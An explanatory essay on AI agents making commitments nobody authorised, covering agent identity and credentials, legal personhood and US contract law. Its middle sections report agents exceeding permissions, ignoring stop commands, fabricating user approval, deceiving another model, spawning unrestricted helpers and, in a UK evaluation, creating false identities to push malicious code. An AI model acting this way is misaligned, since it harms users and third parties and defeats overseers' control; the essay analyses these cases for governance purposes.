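# Unauthorised obligations taken on by AI agents, and whether to give agents formal identity, credentials and rights

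## What is an unauthorised obligation, and what would it mean to give an AI agent an identity?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human review of each step. People and companies use agents to buy goods, open accounts, send messages and accept terms. Some of these actions create obligations, meaning duties another party can enforce, such as a debt, a contract term or a liability for harm. An obligation is unauthorised when the agent took it on without permission from whoever it was working for. Lawyers, engineers and legislators have proposed remedies including identifying numbers for agents, certificates that outsiders can check, public registers, and even the power to own property and be sued.

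In a hypothetical case, a small US firm sets up an AI agent to buy its packaging and tells it to spend no more than $500 an order. The agent finds a supplier that offers a lower unit price to customers who commit for a year. It signs a 12-month contract at $2,000 a month, $24,000 in all, and the owner learns of the contract when the first invoice arrives.

The firm here is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The supplier is the counterparty, the other party to the deal. Authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, in this case to place orders of up to $500. The contract is worth 48 times that limit, and a single monthly instalment is four times the limit.

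Real limits are often less clear. If the supplier had asked for $400 a month, the agent might have treated each delivery as a separate order within its limit, while the owner might have seen a single order for $4,800 over the year, far outside it. Both readings are possible because nobody wrote down what counts as an "order".

The firm may owe the money even if the agent lacked authority. Under the rule of apparent authority, a contract can bind a principal whose own conduct led the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Someone probably loses either way, because if the contract stands, the firm pays for boxes it does not need, and if it does not, the supplier may have bought materials for an order it has lost.

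### Being able to sign and being allowed to sign

To do its job, the agent needed a login for suppliers' websites, a stored payment card and an account with an electronic signature service. The $500 limit was only in the agent's written instructions, which the supplier never saw.

Aashis Luitel describes a smaller version of the problem in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has received a valid access token, a piece of data that an application presents to get into a protected service. The user may have approved that token weeks earlier, for shopping in general. The instruction not to buy stays on the AI provider's systems. The records of the retailer, the AI provider and the payment service can all be accurate without connecting the charge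 to the task.

This is harder to see because engineers use "authorisation" to mean granting access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats identification (which system is this?), authentication (can it prove that?) and authorisation (what may it reach?) as separate problems. It also seeks public comment on how an agent could prove its authority for one specific action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but cannot establish the legal authority behind the act, whether anyone validly granted it, or who answers for the result.

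The firm could only partly match the agent's access to its authority. A card with a $500 limit would block a $24,000 payment, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent that night, because the agent paid nothing and only promised to pay later. The signature account would need its own limit, and the signing service would have to work out what each contract costs.

Many organisations do not automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds the agent's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 11% said that their organisation blocks such actions automatically, 38% that it requires human approval and 24% that it requires a log entry. Token Security, which sells security tools for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, so it had an interest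 in results that showed problems.

If a human purchasing clerk had signed the same contract, the firm would have had someone to hold responsible. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to let another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees to do so. The clerk then has a duty to act only within the authority given, and the firm has grounds for complaint against a clerk who breaches that duty. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction, is also based on the premise that an agent is a person.

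Software does not fit that relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, quotes the Institute's comment that computer programs are currently "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be principals or agents. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Stern and Greenwood, explains that a shopping agent is not a legal entity, so software companies cannot shift liability to it. The model law on electronic transactions, which 49 states have adopted, does have a category of "electronic agent" for programs that act without an individual's review, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains. A program can belong to that category, and help to form a contract, without being a person in law. An "AI agent" is therefore an agent only in the engineer's sense, and the firm in the example cannot recover any money from it.

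### Unregistered to whom?

An agent is unregistered if no record available to the parties concerned links it to an accountable person. Whether an agent fits this definition depends largely on which parties are meant, since the firm, the supplier and the public check different records.

The firm's staff may not know about the agent. A warehouse manager might have set it up with a personal subscription and the company card, and the owner might not have heard of it until the invoice arrived. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about in the past year, half of them more than once, although 68% said they were highly confident that they knew what was running. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some of the unknown ones are presumably old agents that nobody shut down and that still hold working passwords.

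Or the firm may list the agent internally, which doesn't help the supplier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. The developers of seven agents published stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website could check. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from. With most of the others, the packaging supplier's logs would show a visitor with a browser and the firm's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes the same difficulty, that a business may struggle to tell the agent from the human once users hand over their own passwords.

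Official work also covers this area least. Booth and colleagues limit their project at first to agents inside enterprises, where the owner can see and control them, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. The supplier is dealing with an external agent from a source it has no particular reason to trust.

Finally, an agent may not appear in any public record. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill to create a registry of trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the providers of agents would register, and the bill concerns agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks. Even if Congress passed the bill, someone searching the registry might find the company that supplied the packaging firm's software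 but not the packaging firm itself.

### An identifier, a credential and legal standing

Proposals to give AI agents "an identity" can mean giving them at least three different things. An identifier is a name or number that distinguishes one agent from others. A credential is a statement about an agent, such as who owns it or what it may do, that an issuer makes and others can check. Legal standing makes something a legal person, an entity that can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

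Suppose the $24,000 contract bore the identifier PA-7 beside the signature. That identifier would be useful only if people knew what it referred to. It could refer to the underlying AI model, which millions of customers share, to the agent as this firm configured it, or to the one session that ran that night. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) choose something close to the session, which they call an instance and which covers roughly one user and one history of interaction. They compare this to aircraft, where an investigator wants the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, with its maintenance history, because the type alone doesn't identify which aircraft needs inspecting. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish thin identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation, from thick identity, which separates AI systems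 into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals.

The supplier could not learn about the $500 limit from the identifier PA-7 alone. Chan and colleagues therefore pair the identifier with "attributes", which might include the deployer's name or a record of past incidents. They worry about whether a reader can trust these attributes, because someone could alter the information in transit, forge it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

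A credential is meant to deal with that. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out a design that separates two claims, ownership and delegation. Ownership ties the agent to the human responsible for it. Delegation passes limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another, and gives the receiving agent a temporary right to do something. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and issues it a credential to trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission lapses. The packaging firm could issue a similar credential with a $500 limit, and could add a means of revocation, which withdraws a credential before it expires. A supplier whose ordering system read the credential would see that the $24,000 contract exceeded the $500 limit and could refuse to sign. The credential would make no difference to a supplier that did not read it.

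Credentials do not have to identify anyone. A bearer token works like a cloakroom ticket, and as NIST points out, any person or program that gets hold of one can present it. The firm could issue a token for "$500 of packaging, charged to our account" without knowing which agent would use it. Others could then check the authority to buy without identifying the agent.

Unlike an identity or credentials, legal standing changes who owes the money. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell takes the test for it from the Institute's definition of a person, which requires the capacity to possess rights and incur obligations. A corporation passes this test, but a dog or a computer program does not. Powell thinks autonomous systems should pass, and notes that the Institute qualified its remark about programs with the words "at present".

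That test does not require a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign individually. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can have it seized and sold to pay the claim, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for different reasons, related to its standing as an ancestor of the local Māori people. For AI, the paper emphasises the case of an agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be no owner left for a register to identify. This is a serious argument for giving ownerless agents personhood, but a much weaker one for the packaging agent, whose owner is alive, in business and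 easy to find.

If the packaging agent were a legal person and had signed the contract on its own behalf, it would owe the $24,000 and, on the face of it, the firm would not. The supplier could sue the agent and win, but if the agent's account held only the $500 for its next order, the supplier would collect only $500.

Having standing does not necessarily give an AI agent an identity either. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to place software in control of a limited liability company that has no members. Such a company would have a name and could owe a debt, but a supplier who looked it up would not learn which AI system was running it, or whether the system that signed a contract had the company's permission.

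Most current proposals include some of these grants and leave out others. Under S. 5051, providers would register and NIST would find or develop standards for verifying delegation. But as Davis Wright Tremaine observes, the bill does not address when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Blycha and colleagues would register AI systems as legal objects, each linked to an identified legal person, without granting the systems personhood.

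Arbel and colleagues would combine nearly every kind of identity in an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp can hold property and be sued, and its acts count in law only if they carry its digital certificate. If the purchasing agent had worked for an A-corp, the A-corp would have been bound by the contract, and owed the debt, only if the contract carried the certificate. The AI managing the A-corp could have given the agent a certificate valid only up to $500.

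These grants differ in whether they would make unauthorised obligations rarer, make them easier to put right, or give someone a reason to be careless. The $500 credential could have prevented the contract if the supplier had checked it, but a supplier who expects to hold the firm to the deal anyway has little reason to check. An identifier would not have prevented the contract, though it might have let the firm trace the session and find the instruction that went wrong. Legal standing for the agent would let the supplier sue it, but might also free the firm from liability. The firm wrote the agent's instructions and chose what it could sign, and an owner who stands to lose $500 will take less care over both than one who stands to lose $24,000.

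## How do AI agents come to act beyond their authority?

In the packaging example, a mistake in the agent's instructions or access could have led to the $24,000 contract, but so could three other things. The supplier's website might have contained a message that persuaded the agent to sign. The agent might have passed the job to a second agent that never received the $500 limit. Or the agent might have recognised the limit and signed anyway, because a one-year contract was the surest way to get a low price.

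The right remedy depends on whether the agent misread its instructions or understood them and exceeded its authority anyway. Clearer wording helps only with misreading. A spending cap limits the damage in both cases when the agent pays immediately.

There are real cases of all five causes, although most involve files and code rather than contracts. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected several hundred incidents from posts on X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The evidence for each incident is what a user chose to post, usually a screenshot with a comment, and some may be exaggerated or fake.

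One user told Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to "clear the cache", meaning the temporary files of one project. The agent deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs and client work, without asking for confirmation. The instruction left out which folder to clear, and the agent chose the wrong one. The packaging agent would do much the same if it decided for itself what counted as an "order". A person could misread either instruction too, but would probably ask before deleting years of photographs.

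### Access wider than the task

Another agent in the collection had to create a demonstration account with realistic data. It used stored credentials to enter a "Pro" subscription directly into the app's live database, which lifted the limits on free accounts. Nobody had asked it to upgrade the account or get round the payment system. Shaffer Shane and colleagues class this as power-seeking, meaning an attempt to acquire excessive or prohibited resources. A simpler reading is that the credentials allowed far more than the job needed, so only the agent's own judgement could have stopped it from taking a product it hadn't paid for.

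Sometimes an agent has wider access than anyone realises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which versions of its Claude model got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the open internet. The agents could therefore mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

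These incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A small firm that gives an agent a login is unlikely to have the transcripts for such a search, or anyone to carry it out.

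### Persuasion and delegation

An agent can also stay within its access and follow its instructions until a stranger gives it new ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that controlled the treasury of a crypto token. A user asked it for 4 SOL, which are units of the cryptocurrency Solana, and it sent 5.2% of the token's total supply, worth about $270,000. The token's price then fell by 60%. Manipulation explains why the agent paid a stranger, but sending far more than the stranger asked for looks like an ordinary mistake in handling amounts. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss from both errors.

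One agent may also mislead another. In one of the posted transcripts, Anthropic's Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then gave a false reason for the request, and Gemini did the work. If both had been purchasing agents, the misled agent's owner would have had to spot the false reason in a conversation that no human took part in.

When one agent starts another, a limit on the first may not apply to the second. A user reported that Gemini, while in a planning-only mode, started a separate agent with permission to change files, and that this agent made the changes. An overloaded agent called JARVIS created and deployed a helper called VISION without asking its user. In both cases the restriction applied to a particular agent, not to the work. If the packaging firm limited each agent to $500 per order, 48 helpers could each place a $500 order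 and spend $24,000 in total without breaking the limit.

Users can also believe they have delegated work when they have not. One user asked an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, to bring in Claude Opus. The agent failed to start Opus and posed as Opus for seven hours. Anyone who had agreed to the work because they trusted Opus would have been relying on a system that never took part.

### Carrying on past a limit

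Some agents appear to recognise a limit and then exceed it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. An agent with access to a user's email kept deleting and archiving hundreds of messages despite several commands to stop.

In another case, a Claude coding agent generated a message approving its own work: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy". It then put the website live, deleting files in the process, and told the user that they had given the approval. The agent may have confused its own text with the user's. The session now contained an approval that nobody had given, and any scheme that accepts an agent's own records as proof of its authority could treat such an approval as real.

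It is hard to tell from a screenshot whether an agent disregarded a limit or lost track of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data, and they warn that a model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect what drives its output. The difference would not matter to the packaging supplier, but it would matter to the firm, because an agent that loses track of a limit may only need a reminder before each signature.

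### The AI Security Institute incident

Much better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and had full records of what its agents did. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

The agents' task was to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new network with an existing one. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in that configuration. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes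 nine of those runs to Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and sent messages to other real people. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left behind accounts that agents in later runs found and used, so an account's name no longer identified a single agent.

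AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted, and AISI (2026) repeated this finding in October. It did say that some actions had limited real-world effects in contained circumstances, and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

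Several causes were present at once. AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools, but the access was wider than the task needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, which AISI had not previously thought necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to leave the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI's main explanation is that the agent kept looking for any route to its goal, and that deception was a by-product of the search.

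In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether the agent could be defended on the grounds that it took the exercise for a simulation. They placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the evaluation. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

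That second result weakens the defence considerably. If a model can write that an action would harm people and still take it, adding a sentence to its instructions may not be enough. A firm that wants a $500 limit to hold would do better to restrict what the agent can sign than to rely on its understanding of the rule.

The exercise does not show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. The behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 runs (about 21%), but every run involved a hard security task with the usual filters off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

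### Purchases, promises and a job offer

Unlike those agents, Claudius, an agent based on Claude, was trying to do business. It ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, where it found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which built the hardware and software, and it is the best record of an agent doing business. Claudius lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

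Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more shops. The AI shopkeeper, Claudius, could not pay for anything itself, so a human checked each purchase, but this check did not cover promises. A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Cash cancelled the plan after another member of staff pointed out that the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts.

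Claudius also tried to hire someone. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it asked that person to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, saying "This would need CEO approval anyway".

That approval would not have been much protection. Cash had ruled that all financial decisions needed its consent. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic observes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. A second agent is a doubtful safeguard if it can be persuaded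 in the same ways as the first. Forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better than requiring Cash's approval.

Claudius could even be persuaded that someone else was in charge. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had backed one option. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in. If an agent can be wrong about who its boss is, a counterparty learns little by asking it whether the boss approved.

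Anthropic later gave the Wall Street Journal's reporters control of a similar shop to try to break. In the Journal's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes.

These were bad deals, but it is less clear that they were unauthorised. Claudius was responsible for stocking a shop, and a shopkeeper with general authority to buy can make a foolish purchase without exceeding that authority. The job offer is a better example of an unauthorised commitment, because Claudius had no power to hire anyone. Both shops had customers who were deliberately trying to cause trouble, so the results are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often those weaknesses would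 affect an ordinary shop.

Two of the cases from X involved no such provocation. In one, a user asked an agent to retrieve a verification code. The agent ignored repeated commands to stop and used the user's address to sign up for an email service for agents. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok told users for months that human teams would review edits they had submitted to Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopedia. It gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, but no such review existed. Nobody at xAI seems to have approved the promise, and the users who waited had no way to know that.

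### Counting cases on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. AISI funded the work, according to *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible. A total of 895 posts scored 5 or higher. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers had 698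 incidents.

The team checked the scoring on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. This is good evidence that the model interpreted the posts well, but it doesn't show that the posts were true. Most of the incidents were also near the threshold, with 516 of the 698 scoring exactly 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility.

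The 698 incidents don't show how often agents misbehave. Calculating that rate would require the number of occasions on which agents could have misbehaved, and people don't post about the occasions on which they didn't. Dividing 698 by the number of posts would only measure what people write on X. Many incidents also go unposted, because employers forbid posting about them or users don't notice them. The users who do post tend to work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented.

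The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, almost five times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7 times, so a general rise in complaints does not account for the increase. But companies released several more capable agents during those months, and many more people may have started using them. Incidents would then have risen even if agents failed no more often per task.

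The count also covers more than disobedient agents, although it is usually described as a tally of them. The researchers were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer, and they included behaviour that met only half of that definition. For example, they included an AI that invented the results of a financial test, though it did not exceed anyone's authority. An agent that openly bought the wrong thing by mistake would probably have scored too low to be included.

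### Obligations in the record

No published account of these cases reports that a counterparty enforced a contract or tried to. Staff stopped the onion deal and the job offer before anyone was bound. The crypto agent's transfer was an immediate loss and left no debt to collect. The purchases for the newsroom shop created a duty to pay, but nobody seems to have contested it. The email sign-up may have bound the user to the service's terms. The AISI agents' false accounts also came with terms, and GitHub, the platform involved, confirmed that the agents had broken some of them. Nobody has reported a claim for money in either case.

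Shaffer Shane and colleagues mostly describe harms other than unauthorised obligations, such as deleted databases, lost files and services that stopped working. Their highest-scoring incident, the only one to reach 8, was an attack on someone's reputation. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used open-source software matplotlib, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. An act like that could make someone liable for damages, but it does not create a commitment that a court could enforce.

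Other records have the same slant. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's), and two from companies that reported anonymously. METR grades each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, not by whether anyone ended up owing anything. The best-known example of an enforced promise involved Air Canada's chatbot, which answered customers' questions and took no actions of its own.

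The public record contains few enforceable obligations, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur. Someone who receives the wrong goods will probably return them or accept the cost, and neither leaves a public trace. Banks may also not count the purchase as unauthorised. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold users responsible once they have authorised an AI to act. His company has a commercial interest in the problem, but if he is right, a bank's fraud figures would leave out most of these purchases.

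Payment companies can measure how often agents exceed their authority better than researchers can, because they also see the transactions that went well. Google's payment protocol for agents, Fortune explains, records the information each party received, so that they can consult it in a dispute. American Express, according to Kiplinger, is the only card company that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases, so it could compare the number of claims with the number of purchases. That comparison would not include the packaging firm's contract, which the agent signed without using a card.

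## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a commitment nobody authorised?

Under US contract law, the packaging firm probably owes its supplier the $24,000 if the supplier didn't know about the $500 limit and the firm had been paying for the agent's orders without complaint. If the supplier knew about the limit, the firm probably doesn't owe the money.

Those are predictions, since courts have decided very few cases about AI agents. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for them (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Most of the relevant rules are much older than the technology.

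### Contracts that no human reads

The firm cannot avoid the contract just because none of its staff read it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it. The Act defines this as a program or similar tool "used independently to initiate an action", or to answer electronic messages, without a person's review at the time. The packaging agent fits that definition because it found the supplier and signed the contract while the owner was busy with something else.

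The rule applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so the supplier has to show attribution under some other law.

E-SIGN lets states replace its general rule with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. 49 states have adopted it, all but New York, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the US law firm Proskauer. Under section 14 of the Act, which Massachusetts enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human.

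Under the brief attribution rule in section 9 of the Uniform Act, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and a person's acts include those of their software. The drafters gave the example of a company's computer that orders goods when stock reaches a preset level. The packaging contract is harder to attribute because the agent went outside the limits the firm had set. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs arrived.

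Sales law raises the same problem of authorisation. For goods priced at $500 or more, most states require a record signed by the buyer or the buyer's authorised agent before a seller can enforce the sale. An electronic signature is enough, but the firm can argue that neither it nor anyone it had authorised signed.

### Real and apparent authority

A human agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. A clerk with a limit of $500 an order could not reasonably believe that the owner wanted a $24,000 commitment. Authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). But an explicit limit overrides any authority implied by the owner's general aim of buying cheap packaging, even if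 a cheap annual contract would serve that aim.

If the supplier had asked for $400 a month, the clerk could reasonably have treated each delivery as a separate order. The clerk would then have had actual authority, and the contract would bind the firm whatever the supplier believed.

This test is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and because a program cannot consent, as agency in the strict sense requires. The American Law Institute treats programs as instruments of their users and holds that a user is responsible for a malfunctioning program as for any other faulty instrument, even if nobody anticipated the fault.

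A court could therefore treat the agent as a tool and its signature as the firm's own. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had wrongly reinstated after the customer's accident. The court reasoned that the insurer's own people had supplied the computer's data and instructions. A court could instead borrow the rule of apparent authority and ask what the firm had led the supplier to believe.

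Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as a tool matters if the AI wrote "I am authorised to sign annual contracts" to the supplier. Under agency law, that sentence carries very little weight, because apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct, not the agent's own claims. But if the AI is only a tool, the sentence comes from the firm, much like a letter on its headed paper. Denying AI agents any legal status may therefore make their users responsible for more of what the agents say.

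Under apparent authority, the supplier would rely on the login in the firm's name, the stored card and the working signature account that it could see. If the firm had also paid the supplier for 30 earlier orders of about $300 each, that history would support a belief that the agent could buy packaging. It would be weaker evidence that the agent could commit the firm for a year, because the contract is 80 times the size of a usual order. The supplier would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable if it normally wants a director's signature on annual contracts and didn't ask for one here. It would have an easier case if it sells annual plans online to anyone with an account.

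There is a good case for making the firm bear the loss, because it could have restricted the signature account and the supplier couldn't see the agent's instructions. However, the supplier could have telephoned the firm to check that the agent had authority, and a rule that always protected suppliers would reward those that never check.

### After the first invoice

The owner's response to the first invoice may matter more than anything the agent did. A principal who approves an unauthorised act afterwards ratifies it, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start. Paying the $2,000 after reading the contract would almost certainly ratify it, and accepting a second month's boxes without objecting might too.

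Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. If a bookkeeper paid the invoice thinking it covered a single delivery, the firm could argue that it knew nothing about the other 11 months. That argument gets weaker with each payment, and it would be weak from the start if the invoice said "month 1 of 12". The firm also can't ratify only the attractive part of the deal, by keeping the discount on one delivery and rejecting the 12-month commitment it depended on.

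A second AI agent might pay the invoice after finding a signed contract for the same amount, $2,000 a month. A court would then have to decide whether information in the firm's software counts as the firm's knowledge. Delaware's June 2026 draft bill for AI-managed companies has its own rule on this question.

An owner who wants to escape a commitment made by its AI agent should object quickly. Under the sales law that most states share, a business that receives a written confirmation from another business generally has ten days to object in writing. After that, it can no longer use the lack of a signature as a defence, but it can still argue that there was no contract.

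Even if the contract binds the firm, the firm may not have to pay the full $24,000. Suppose it pays for one month and cancels, leaving $22,000 unpaid. If the supplier can sell the same boxes elsewhere for $1,800 a month, it loses $200 a month for 11 months, or $2,200, plus the cost of finding the new buyer. If the boxes carry the firm's logo and nobody else wants them, the loss could be several times larger. If there was no contract but the firm used the first delivery, it would probably owe a fair price for those boxes.

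### Can the firm undo its agent's mistake?

Section 10 of the Uniform Act, which Arizona has enacted as *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the other side reasonably asks, and have taken no benefit from them. The parties cannot remove this right by contract.

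Section 10 applies only to an error that an individual makes while dealing with the other side's software. The drafters explained that it does not cover an electronic agent's own error, so it does not help the packaging firm, whose own software made the mistake. If the supplier's sales clerk had typed $200 a month into the agent's order form instead of $2,000, section 10 might have let the clerk undo the deal. Even then, a court might not extend an individual's right to a company whose employee made the error.

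The drafters wanted to encourage whoever runs an electronic agent to add a confirmation step for the people dealing with it. This step helps the supplier's clerk but does not protect the firm from its own agent.

Another rule in Section 10 might help the firm. If both parties agree to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The rule covers errors by machines, and the procedure can be as simple as a telephone call. If the supplier had agreed to ring the owner about any order over $500 and didn't, the firm would have a reasonable argument. It would still have to persuade a court that the contract contained an "error" at all, because the supplier received exactly what the agent sent.

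Otherwise the firm must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A party can usually cancel a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for it, and was not a risk it had taken on. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Enforcing an order for a year of boxes at a fair price is not unconscionable, and the supplier had no reason to suspect anything. A court might also decide that a firm takes the risk of such mistakes when it lets software sign contracts. The firm would have a much better case if the agent had ordered two million boxes when the firm normally bought 500.

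### How the answer changes with the facts

If the firm had emailed the supplier when it opened the account to say that its software could spend up to $500 an order, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to sign for $24,000. At $400 a month the supplier would have a better case, because it could read each delivery as an order within the limit, and the firm chose the unclear wording. A credential stating the limit could give the same notice as the email, if the supplier's system read it.

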